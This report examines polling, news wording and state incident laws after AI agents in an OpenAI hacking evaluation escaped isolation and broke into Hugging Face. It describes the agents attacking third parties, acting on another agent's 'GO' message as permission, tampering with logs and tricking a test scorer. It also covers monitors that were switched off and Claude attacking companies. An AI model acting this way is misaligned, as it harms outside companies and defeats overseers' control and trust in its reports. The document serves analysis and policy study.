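Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a poll by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's survey organisation. AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults from a probability panel on 24–28 September. 64% thought AI was developing too fast in the United States, and 8% thought it was developing too slowly. About eight in ten said keeping AI under human control should be a very or extremely important priority for the government, and about as many said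 the same about protecting workers.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone poll released two days later, asked "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" It found that 38% of Americans were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. The combined 73% made headlines, but respondents could easily count as concerned, because the question asks about what "could potentially" happen and a person can be somewhat concerned about something they consider very unlikely.

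Questions about likelihood give lower numbers. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters polled from 29 May to 3 June thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. Only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. In the 2023 AIMS survey, cited by Pauketat and colleagues in the Corion paper, 48% agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction. Most other measures of concern rose over those three years, so the gap between the two extinction figures probably comes from differences in wording and in who took part.

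Two September polls covered scenarios close to a containment incident. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and that most want to slow AI development but not stop it. When Quinnipiac asked people which concerned them more, 52% chose "AI being used by humans to do harm to humanity" and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing harm.

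The two answers don't show how many people see AI as a tool and how many see it as an agent, because someone can believe that AI agents have goals of their own and still think that human criminals are the bigger danger. The question also gave no option to people who mainly fear careless companies. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, fits neither answer well. OpenAI did not use its models to harm anyone, and the models got out partly because its monitors were off.

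In a Quinnipiac poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. And 86% supported making AI developers meet independent safety standards, even if this slows them down.

### Comparing polls from before and after

Only surveys conducted after 21 July, when OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face, can show how the public reacted to the news. Roser's comparison of five surveys, published in November, found more negative than positive views in every one, but the pollsters had finished four of them before 21 July. In one of these four, by Pew Research Center (2026), 52% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life and 9% were more excited than concerned. Pew published a report on it in mid-September, but the interviews took place on 22–28 June.

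Only one of the five surveys, an Ipsos poll in October, came after the incidents. In that poll, 17% of respondents called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good". The poll shows that opinion was negative by then, but not whether it had become more negative.

The Quinnipiac polls allow a better comparison because the same pollster asked the same question before and after the break-in. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. In September the figure was 53%. The March poll reached 1,397 people, and if the September sample was about as large, a rise of more than about three points is unlikely. But the question was about day-to-day life, and somebody could read about the break-in and become much more worried about AI agents without expecting one to harm them in their daily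 life.

Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% held this view in February, and AP-NORC found 64% in September. The similarity is partly a coincidence, because 16% of Pew's respondents were not sure, while nearly everyone in AP-NORC's poll gave an opinion. Among people with an opinion, about 75% in Pew's poll and 65% in AP-NORC's thought AI was advancing too quickly. The difference may reflect a fall, but pollsters using different wording can easily get results ten points apart when opinion has not changed.

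| Question | Before 21 July 2026 | After | How comparable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does more harm than good in daily life | 55% (Quinnipiac University Poll, March) | 53% (Quinnipiac University Poll, September) | Same pollster and question |
| AI is developing too fast | 63% (Pew Research Center, February); 71% (YouGov, May) | 64% (Labow, September) | Different pollsters and answer options |
| Trust in AI companies or their leaders | 23% (*Public opinion on AI safety*, 2023) | 24% (Quinnipiac University Poll, September) | Different wording, three years apart |

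None of these rows shows a rise in concern. Trust in AI companies was already low in 2023, so the finding that 74% distrusted their leaders in September isn't evidence that the incidents reduced that trust.

The September polls could also have missed a short-lived reaction, such as alarm that jumped in late July and faded by the end of August. The Annenberg Public Policy Center ran a national survey from 16 June to 19 July, closing two days before OpenAI's announcement. If it had run two weeks longer, researchers could have compared people who answered just before the news with people who answered just after, a much cleaner test than any of these poll comparisons.

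### Other reasons for concern

Some polls suggest that worry about AI has grown. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a poll from 18–21 September. A rise by then could have several causes, some of which predate the incidents.

Concern about AI has grown since 2021, when Pew first asked its question and concerned Americans outnumbered excited ones by about two to one. By June 2026, the ratio was more than five to one. Young adults soured on AI especially fast. In May, Gallup (2026) found that 47% of Americans aged 18 to 29 thought AI does more harm than good, up from 36% a year earlier. Jobs seem to be a large part of the reason. In *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, which also uses data from June, McClain and Park (2026) link the continued rise in concern to worry about job losses.

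Other causes of public worry arose at about the same time as the incidents. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) mentions that leaders of AI companies had called for a slowdown, that President Trump had opposed one, and that data centres had become an issue in the midterm elections. The truck driver interviewed for the article was afraid of self-driving trucks, not of escaped models. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) likewise connects a mid-September poll with warnings from industry figures. Some of those warnings may have been a response to the break-ins, so the incidents could have influenced people who never read about Hugging Face. Polls that measure only how worried people are cannot separate these effects.

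The clearest change is a widening political split. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Both groups had access to the same news about the break-ins, so a reaction to that news alone should have moved both at least a little. Trump's opposition to a slowdown could explain the split more easily.

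In YouGov's poll at the end of May, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In AP-NORC's September poll, the figures were 76% and 54%, so the gap had grown from 5 points to 22. Part of that increase may come from the change of pollster. The split on other questions had also started earlier. In Pew's June survey, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI. The incidents could still have alarmed liberals while party loyalty kept conservatives from reacting, but testing this would require asking people about the incidents.

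### The public and the experts

The public seems both more sceptical than experts that sentient AI is possible and more willing to believe that it already exists, though the available comparison is loose. According to the literature that Pauketat and colleagues review in the Corion paper, most experts think sentient AI is possible, and experts agree that it doesn't exist yet. In the 2024 AIMS survey, only 35% of the public thought it possible, while 17% thought it already existed.

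Much of the difference comes from the 40% of the public who were unsure. If they had been made to choose, a majority of the public might also have called sentient AI possible. The experts also answered different questions at different times, and a philosopher who works on consciousness may mean something narrower by "sentient" than most survey respondents do. These figures can't show that experts attribute less agency to AI than the public does, because sentience isn't agency, and an expert could easily think that a model plans without thinking that it feels.

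### Worry does not reveal what people think AI is

A poll on AI risk reports a single percentage for people who are worried for different reasons. Two people can both tell Quinnipiac that they are very concerned, one because they expect AI to scheme against us and the other because they expect companies to connect unreliable software to important systems. The experts' statements were ambiguous in the same way, since some of those who rejected words like "rogue" were among the most worried.

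There is some evidence that people can worry about AI without believing it can feel. In a survey by Clearer Thinking, AI suffering was by a clear margin the least worrying of 16 concerns about AI, though the respondents may not be representative of the public. This result doesn't rule out that people fear AI partly because they see it as having agency.

Support for regulation is no better as a guide to what people think AI is, and it depends heavily on the options a pollster offers. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on AI risk, found in October 2025 that just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause in advanced AI development until it is proven safe. In Quinnipiac's September poll, where slowing down was one of four options, only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety, and 47% preferred to slow down.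 Quinnipiac's lower figure for stopping is very unlikely to mean that the incidents had made Americans less cautious.

If a survey found that people who see more of a mind in AI also support regulating it more, there would be several possible explanations. Seeing a mind in AI may frighten people into wanting laws. People who already want laws may pay more attention to stories about scheming models and come to see more of a mind in them. Something else could also raise both. Similarly, perceived mind and expected harm both increased in AIMS between 2021 and 2023, but ChatGPT's release in between could have made AI seem cleverer and more dangerous without either belief causing the other.

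The Corion experiments are more informative here because the researchers controlled what people read. The descriptions had a very large effect on how much of a mind people saw in an assistant, but small, inconsistent effects on support for bans. If surveys find a strong link between the two, most of it probably isn't because seeing a mind in AI makes people want bans.

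## How to describe an incident to the public

Most people who hear about the Hugging Face break-in will see a headline or a short news story rather than read OpenAI's full account. Since July, journalists, researchers and employees of AI companies have argued about which words such stories should use to describe what the models did.

### The Associated Press guidance and its critics

On 23 September 2026, the Associated Press (AP), whose stylebook many newsrooms follow, wrote on X that "Artificial intelligence systems do not think, feel, want or understand." It told writers to avoid language that gives AI human characteristics, according to *AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown* (Landymore, 2026). The AP also advised journalists that month to explain what a system does, how well it works, who built it and whom it could affect. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can’t Really ‘Go Rogue’* quotes this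 advice and applies it to the break-ins.

The post on X repeated a warning the AP first gave in 2023, when it added AI to its stylebook and cautioned against attributing human characteristics to it. The AP also asked journalists to remember that people with their own biases and aims build these systems, as Meir explained in *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook*. In May 2026 the AP added an entry on "AI agent", describing it as a system designed to act autonomously on behalf of a person or institution, according to Talking Biz News. A reporter who follows the stylebook can therefore write that a system acted autonomously, but not that it wanted anything.

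Some people wanted the AP to go further. PetaPixel's *AP Stylebook Was Asked to Ban 'Hallucinate' When Referring to AI Mistakes* (2026) reports an August request on Bluesky to ban "hallucinate" as "inaccurate" and "industry-friendly". The September post drew criticism from the other side, including from employees of three companies whose models had broken into other people's systems.

Alan Rozenshtein, who works at Anthropic, doubted that a style book should make "such confident metaphysical pronouncements". The AP could answer this objection by telling reporters not to write that a system understands something unless they can show that it does. The AP would then not have to take a position on whether machines can understand.

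Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, argued that people often use words like mourning and loving without meaning them literally. His example was an AP film review that described the robot Optimus Prime that way. Readers don't take a review of a *Transformers* film as news about what robots can do, but someone reading about a break-in can't easily tell whether "the model understood" is a figure of speech or a finding.

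Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote that AIs "clearly think and understand", and that any definition of thinking is flawed if it excludes systems that can solve famous mathematical problems by themselves. The argument is reasonable if thinking means solving hard problems, but it doesn't show that the systems want or feel anything.

The AP's four verbs require different kinds of evidence. "Think," "want" and "understand" mostly describe agency, while "feel" describes experience. In the remarks Landymore quotes, none of the three critics claimed that AI can feel, although Landymore's full headline is about feelings.

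The AP's more practical advice is sound, but a story about a containment incident also needs to include what people had told the system to do and which safeguards were on.

### Bender and Inie's substitutes

In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (2026), the linguist Emily Bender and the researcher Nanna Inie argue that humanlike wording oversells AI and obscures the people who build and use it. In *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization* (2026), they classify such wording and suggest detailed replacements.

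| Class | Common wording | Suggested substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Cognition | "Goal"; "hallucination"; "model mistakes" | "Success condition"; "undesirable output"; "model errors" |
| Emotion | ChatGPT "struggles"; a user "coaxes" it | None, since they hold that computers have no emotions to describe |
| Communication | "Prompt"; "answer"; "chatbot" | "Text input"; "output"; "conversation simulator" |
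| Agency | "ChatGPT assisted students"; "AI agent" | "The students used ChatGPT"; "probabilistic, unverified software manipulator" |
| Human roles | "Tutor"; "co-creator" | A description of the tool and what it does |
| Names and pronouns | "Claude" | "Anthropic's conversation simulator" |

Bender and Inie admit that some of these are clunky, but they think it is no bad thing if writers have to stop and consider what a system does. (They picked the substitute for "AI agent" partly for its ugly acronym.)

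Bender and Inie recommend wording that presents people, rather than AI, as the ones acting. This works well for ordinary products. "The students used ChatGPT" is usually more accurate than "ChatGPT assisted students", because the students started the exchange and decided what to do with the text. But in the Hugging Face case, the same change produces "OpenAI used its models to hack Hugging Face", which is false because nobody at OpenAI meant that to happen. Bender and Inie also suggest using a less agentive verb. "OpenAI's software gained access to Hugging Face's servers" is true, but readers can't tell from it whether someone at OpenAI had ordered it.

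Replacing "goal" with "success condition" makes it harder to explain why the agents kept attacking Hugging Face. The success condition in OpenAI's version of the test was the correct flag, which most of the agents already had. They continued because they expected a second check. A writer could report only that the agents' messages mentioned a second check and that the attack continued, but readers would then have to infer the connection.

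### What goal-language is good for

The sentence "The models were looking for the answers to the test" is short and explains why software that was supposed to solve a puzzle ended up in another company's systems.

Describing an incident in terms of agency can also help readers predict what a system will do next. According to OpenAI, an agent wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on their shared message board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent called this an authorisation and continued. A reader who learns that the agent took another agent's message as permission can guess that a forged message might work too, and that better isolation alone would not fix this. OpenAI seems to have concluded something similar, since it is now building tasks to train its models to distrust unauthorised instructions.

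Purely mechanical wording can hide that nobody asked for the attack. In its August account, OpenAI warned of "dangerous actions that no human directed". If a reporter wrote instead that "a test malfunctioned and exposed data", readers might imagine an accidental leak, and they would not learn that the software had picked out a company and worked for days to get in.

Even critics of humanlike wording find it hard to avoid mentioning goals. In Columbia Journalism Review, the columnist Anika Collier Navaroli compares OpenAI's agents to a young relative who got a tablet onto a hotel's Wi-Fi without asking. Navaroli argues that nobody would say the child had escaped containment, because the child just had good pattern recognition and "a ton of motivation". This is a good argument against the word "rogue" but a poor one against talk of agency, because a motivated child is an agent and the motivation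 helps explain what the child did.

### What it leaves out

"The AI decided to hack a company" sounds complete, so a reader may not notice that OpenAI's own decisions are missing. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) argues that responsibility seems less clear when a system "decided" something than when a company configured, tested and deployed a product with known limitations. It therefore recommends that laws reserve "decide" for people and institutions. Instead of writing that "AI verifies identity", officials could name the contractor that runs the face-matching software and the developer that trained it.

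Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026), of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argue that humanlike wording lets big technology companies control the debate about regulation. They want people to make clear that AI systems are "products—not people".

Brookings acknowledges that "agent" began as a legitimate technical term for a system that selects actions to do well on some measure. This describes OpenAI's models quite accurately, but readers may take the word to mean more.

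Describing AI in terms of goals can also suggest motives that nobody has shown. Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, wrote that the models had "autonomously decided to hack another company", which is defensible because nobody had told them to do it. "Rogue" is harder to defend because it suggests a rebellion, whereas the agents were trying to do well on OpenAI's own test. The German broadcaster DW attributed the word to OpenAI in its headline *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026), but OpenAI's post from the day before doesn't contain it.

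Developers make the same mistake. OpenAI wrote that the agent that received the "GO" message "forgot its initial qualms". The published evidence consists of a written objection, a pause, a message from another agent and a decision to continue. The agent could have done all this without forgetting anything, and its own words suggest that it thought it now had permission. Bender and Inie quote a test that the computer scientist Drew McDermott proposed in 1976. A researcher who has named part of a program UNDERSTAND should rename it G0034 and see whether anyone still believes that it understands. If OpenAI had written "G0034ed" instead of "forgot", no reader would have concluded from the evidence that the agent forgot its qualms.

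Sentences about companies can mislead in a similar way. The Axios headline *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) treats OpenAI as a single observer, which may give the impression that the company recognised a danger and ignored it. But it seems that what one team saw in May didn't reach the people who led the response in July, a failure that needs a different remedy.

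### What the experiments can settle

Among critics of humanlike wording, Bender and Inie expect it to produce misplaced trust, while Davis argues in *AI needs a new vocabulary* that it can exaggerate perceived threats. The wording experiments found little sign of either effect after a single reading. Bender and Inie worked on one of these experiments, the 2024 study with invented products.

Hou and colleagues also tested whether readers pick up humanlike language from what they read. Before and after reading, participants described a picture of a conversation between a person and a chatbot, and an AI model counted the humanlike phrases. The count rose no more among those who had read humanlike articles about language models than among those who had read plain ones (a Bayes factor of 18 in favour of no difference). The results for articles about recommendation systems were inconclusive.

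People used more humanlike phrases about AI after reading about its dangers. Hou and colleagues call the evidence for this strong, but they report a Bayes factor of 2.7, which is weak by their own standard. If the result holds up, alarm may cause some of the talk about scheming machines, rather than the other way around.

There is also little evidence that describing an AI as having goals protects companies. In the blame experiments, more blame for an AI did not clearly mean less for its developer. However, Hou and colleagues used a coarse measure of responsibility, in which participants ranked the user, the developer and the AI with no ties allowed. It would have shown no change for someone who became much angrier with the AI but still ranked the developer first.

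A reader who never learns that OpenAI's monitors were off can't blame the company for that, however neutral the wording. Nobody seems to have tested how much such omissions matter in a real incident report, although participants in the bank experiment did blame a negligent developer heavily. The critics are right that the story should include the company's choices, but replacing "decided" with a plainer verb doesn't add them.

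These experiments may also be a poor guide to how people react to headlines. Hou and colleagues' participants had read several pages, so they had plenty of facts. Someone who sees a dozen words on a phone has to guess most of the facts from the verb, so wording could matter more. The effects on officials, and on people who read such stories for months, are also unknown.

The case for describing a model's behavior in terms of goals is just as untested on ordinary readers. Nobody has given newspaper readers different descriptions of the same incident and then asked them to predict what the model would do next.

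### One break-in, three headlines

Suppose that a reporter had to write about the Hugging Face case on 26 August, when OpenAI published its fuller account. One version could make the agents the actors:

> **AI agents escape test and hack Hugging Face**
>
> AI agents broke out of an isolated test in July, worked together and spent days breaking into the AI company Hugging Face to find the answers.

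Another could make the company the actor:

> **OpenAI safety failures led to Hugging Face breach**
>
> OpenAI tested its AI models' hacking skills in July with safeguards reduced and key monitors off, which led to the exposure of private data at another company, Hugging Face.

A third could include both:

> **OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face during test with reduced safeguards**
>
> OpenAI's models hacked into another company, Hugging Face, in July to find the answers to a hacking test. Nobody had told them to attack a real company, but OpenAI had reduced their safeguards and was not running monitors that it now says would have raised the alarm in time. OpenAI says the models obtained some private data. It is still reviewing how it responded to earlier signs.

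The table shows what a reader would learn from each.

| Fact | Agents as actors | Company as actor | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | A test of some kind; not what OpenAI had asked for | A hacking test; not that the attack was uninstructed | A hacking test, with no order to attack a real company |
| Safeguards | The agents got past isolation; not that OpenAI had reduced other safeguards | Safeguards reduced and monitors off; not that the test was isolated | The same as in the company version |
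| Behaviour | Days of joint work to find the answers | Nothing | A search for the answers; not that the agents worked together |
| Harm | A break-in, without details | Exposure of private data | Some private data obtained; not that accounts on four other services were affected |
| Uncertainty | Nothing | Nothing | OpenAI is the source, and its review is unfinished |

The first version doesn't mention OpenAI at all. Readers of the second might think someone had simply left a database open. The third is more informative, partly because it is more than twice as long, but it omits the isolation that the models defeated, which makes OpenAI look more careless than it was. If only one sentence fits, it should probably include both that nobody ordered the attack and that OpenAI had reduced the safeguards, because readers can't infer either fact from the other.

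Headlines in July had mixed success at combining the two. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company’s Systems by Mistake* (2026) leaves unclear whose mistake it was. OpenAI had not intended the attack, but its agents were trying to get into Hugging Face, and one noted that it was attacking a third party. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) names both the company and its technology, but it blames one model, while OpenAI had blamed a combination of models in its post that day.

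The known facts also changed quickly. On 16 July, not even Hugging Face knew whose system had broken in, so a careful reporter could not have named OpenAI as the actor that day. Later that month, Fortune (2026) reported that another company, Modal Labs, said OpenAI's agent had accessed its systems too. In August, OpenAI described a narrower intrusion, into an application that one of Modal's customers was running on Modal's platform. Stories from 21 July that presented the damage as fully known were soon out of date.

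### When the developer writes the first account

Reporters depend on the developer for most of these details, and how it presents them can draw attention to the model. In the title of its first post in July, OpenAI said it and Hugging Face had partnered "to address security incident during model evaluation", without identifying a cause. In the text, it described the models as "hyperfocused" and said they went to "extreme lengths", but it used drier phrases for its own part, such as "reduced cyber refusals for evaluation purposes".

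The August account has a timeline with 16 entries. Thirteen are about what the agents did, and three are about what OpenAI did: it rebuilt a service, noticed unusual activity and escalated its response. The timeline omits the team's observation in late May and the decision to run the test without monitors, although OpenAI discusses both elsewhere in the account. OpenAI also quotes the agents celebrating ("MAJOR BREAKTHROUGH!"), asking each other to wait and arguing about ethics, but quotes nothing that its own staff wrote when they first noticed something odd.

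OpenAI's emphasis on the agents may not be a tactic. The agents' reasoning was new, and other developers can learn from it. OpenAI also wrote that the incident "should never have occurred", and it supplied the facts for critical stories, including the one about warning signs. The emphasis could still influence what reporters write, though nobody has tested this. A reporter with pages of quotations from the agents and none from the staff will find it easier to write about the agents.

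### A checklist for reporters, laboratories and officials

Some of the advice below rests on experiments, but these used invented stories or neutral articles, and participants usually answered within minutes. The rest is judgment based on the 2026 cases.

| Advice | Mainly for | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| State whether a person or the system chose the harmful act | Everyone | Experiment: this strongly affected how much people blamed the AI |
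| State what the developer did or failed to do beforehand | Everyone | Partly experiment: people blamed a negligent developer heavily, but nobody has tested leaving the negligence out |
| If you call a system autonomous, make clear that this doesn't mean it can feel | Reporters | Experiment: explicit information about feelings greatly reduced the tendency to infer them from autonomy |
| Put more effort into the facts than into removing every humanlike verb | Reporters | Experiment for long, neutral articles; judgment for headlines |
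| Give the evidence for any belief or motive | Reporters and laboratories | Judgment |
| Say which limit the system crossed instead of calling it "rogue" | Reporters | Judgment |
| Put staff decisions in the same timeline as the model's actions | Laboratories | Judgment |
| Name the developer, tester and deployer, and reserve "decide" for people in legal texts | Officials | Judgment |
| Give the source and date of each claim, and say what is still unknown | Everyone | Judgment |

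Anthropic would not have needed to issue a retraction if it had followed the advice on beliefs. In July, it could have accurately reported that Claude wrote that the targets were part of a simulation, without adding that Claude believed it.

Reserving "decide" for people makes more sense in a law than in a news story, because in a law the verb can determine who has a duty. Officials who collect incident reports also need a way to record that no person chose what the system did. A reporting form could have separate fields for what people had instructed, which safeguards were running and what the system then did, so that the company wouldn't have to choose between describing the incident as a rogue model or as a faulty test.

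## Policy responses aimed at the model or at the company

A reporting form is useful only if companies have to fill it in, and no American law clearly required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in. Since July, legislators and companies have proposed or adopted many measures, including new reporting rules. Some measures target the model by limiting what developers may build or changing how it behaves. Others target the company by requiring it to secure its tests, monitor them or disclose what went wrong.

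| Measure | Effect on the model | Effect on the company |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligent AI | Nobody may build the most capable models | Developers must stop some of their work |
| Pause in training | Delays more capable models | Gives staff time to improve security |
| Behaviour tests and alignment training | Reveal or reduce harmful tendencies | Little |
| Secure test environments | None | Fewer ways out of a test |
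| Monitoring | Can stop a model in the middle of a harmful act | Staff must watch and respond |
| Independent audits | Depends on what the auditor may examine | Depends on what the auditor may examine |
| Incident reporting | None directly | Developers must tell the state about some failures |

### Bans, pauses and tests before release

The measure aimed most directly at models is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). It has not become law. In November, Casar said a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI was a priority for the next Congress.

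A ban that covered only superintelligence would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI's models were not superintelligent. A pause on advanced development might have prevented it, but only if the pause had started before OpenAI trained those models.

Pausing work on a model can also be a way of fixing the company, because it gives the company time to repair its own defences. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI also paused some internal work on Astra, an upcoming model that it thought might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, until it had stronger security controls. These pauses were voluntary, and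 a Google DeepMind employee quoted by The Next Web still wanted governments to step in, because only the leading companies are in a position to slow down.

Many proposals focus on a model's release, which was irrelevant in the Hugging Face case. In June, President Trump signed an executive order that lets the federal government vet the most advanced systems for up to a month before public release, according to *AI models’ breakout from human control sparks ‘told-you-so’ moment*. OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the damage, so a check before release would have come too late or not at all. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode, wrote that the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to policymakers.

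### What the three state laws count as an incident

Three states have passed laws on frontier models, defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

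*California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025), *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026) and the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly) all define a "critical safety incident" in the same four clauses.

| Clause | What the model must do | Harm required | Hugging Face case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) | Nothing | Death or bodily injury | No, nobody was hurt |
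| 2. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" | Give expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | The conduct fits, but the harm was far too small |
| 3. Loss of control | Get out of control | Death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody was hurt |
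| 4. Deception | Deceive its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this | None, but the conduct must show a materially higher catastrophic risk | Arguable |

Only clause 1 can apply when the model does nothing, for example when a person steals it, and even then someone must get hurt. Clause 2 requires autonomous behaviour or loss of control unless the model helped with a weapon. Harm alone does not trigger any clause, and neither does a security failure that injures nobody.

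The second and third clauses fairly closely describe what OpenAI's agents did, but set a much higher threshold for harm. If the same agents had disabled a hospital's computers and a patient had died, OpenAI would probably have had to report it under the third clause. The agents' conduct and OpenAI's mistakes could have been the same in both cases.

### Did the agents deceive OpenAI?

The deception clause is the only one that might apply. Greenblatt (2026), one of the outside investigators, reports that the agents worked together over several days to trick the test's scorer into accepting cheats, including by trying to tamper with logs. A state lawyer could call this deception aimed at OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI could answer that the scorer grades a test and isn't a control on the model, and that the agents were trying to pass the test, not to escape supervision.

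California's AI law excludes an evaluation only if it was "designed to elicit this behavior", which here means deceiving the developer. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* treats it as settled that the exclusion covers OpenAI's evaluation, but ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking. OpenAI has a better argument on the law's last condition, that the behaviour must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, because reasonable people can disagree about whether tampering with a test's logs does so.

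California's officials decided that the law did not apply. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. The investigators published their evidence of log tampering only on 26 August, so Snow may not have considered it. *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company* (Bailey, 2026) had concluded in July that the incident would not have triggered a report under any of the three laws. That is probably right, but less certain for clause 4 than for the other clauses.

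Clause 4 makes a company's legal duty depend partly on how much agency officials see in its model. Officials have a reason to demand a report if they think the agents were trying to fool OpenAI. But if they see the model only as a tool that produces whatever scored well in training, they may not recognise any deception, and the company then has nothing to report.

### How fast, and to whom

In all three states the duty to report would fall on OpenAI as the developer. Hugging Face could have reported the incident as a member of the public but would not have had to. The table counts from 20 July, when OpenAI concluded that its own models were probably behind the break-in, and assumes that the incident qualified.

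| State | Recipient | Deadline | Latest date for Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery | 4 August |
| New York | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after determining, or having good reason to believe, that an incident occurred | 23 July, had the law been in force |
| Illinois | The state emergency agency and the Attorney General | 72 hours after having good reason to believe it | 23 July, had the law been in force |

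If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours and let the developer go to the police or another suitable authority.

OpenAI told the public on 21 July, sooner than any of these laws would have required it to tell a state office. The public would also have learned less from a report to the state, because all three laws exempt such reports from public records requests and provide only for anonymised yearly summaries.

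This doesn't show that companies can be left to disclose incidents on their own. OpenAI agents also took over an old German wiki in May, and the public heard about it only in September. OpenAI seems to have known for months, according to Techdirt. SB 53 did not cover that case either.

### The definition New York dropped

New York legislators had considered a much broader definition. In the RAISE bill of March 2025, a "safety incident" included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" and the "critical failure of any technical or administrative controls". Either event had to provide evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, but the harm did not have to occur.

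The first of these triggers concerns what the model did and the second what the company failed to do, so an official could apply the second without deciding whether the model had deceived anyone. The Hugging Face break-in would probably have met both, though OpenAI could have disputed the evidence of increased risk.

According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), Governor Kathy Hochul wanted to bring the bill close to California's law, including its 15-day reporting deadline. Legislative leaders won back the 72-hour deadline and the duty to report incidents on reasonable belief, but agreed to adopt most of California's language. As a result, New York gets reports sooner than California does, but about far fewer incidents than the original bill would have covered.

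For Hugging Face, the broader definition would have mattered more than the faster deadline. On 27 June, a security tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity, which staff traced to a run of ExploitGym. The on-call responders advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. On 5 July, OpenAI found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. If a duty to report failed controls within 72 hours had applied to that discovery, OpenAI would have had to report it by 8 July, three days before the agents got into Hugging Face's production systems. A state office might not have understood the report or acted in time, but somebody outside OpenAI would have had a reason to ask why the company had resumed the tests on 7 July.

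On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. This would cover the break-ins at Hugging Face and at the companies Claude attacked. It would not cover Claude's false murder tip or the takeover of OpenAI's own internal service, which involved no third party, although OpenAI separately asked for stronger protection of internal systems.

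SB 53 already covers unreleased models. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including from models that get around oversight, and must regularly send the state summaries of their risk assessments. The gap is in the law's definition of an incident. The yearly review that the law provides for covers only the definitions of which models and developers are subject to it, so legislators who want to change the definition of an incident will have to start that work themselves.

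### Who audits whom

The outside investigation of the Hugging Face case covered the agents thoroughly but OpenAI's staff hardly at all. Three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. According to Mission Local, the investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded.

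The decision on 27 June to let the run continue fell outside those dates. OpenAI disclosed it in its own report, published the same day as the investigators' report, so the restriction did not keep it secret, but no outsider has published an assessment of it. Calvin praised the investigators' report but said it hardly touched on OpenAI's organisational failures.

Illinois will be the first state to require yearly independent audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). From 2028, a developer with more than $500 million in revenue must hire an auditor that has no financial interest in the company and show the auditor unredacted documents. The auditor must assess the company's internal controls, and the company must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

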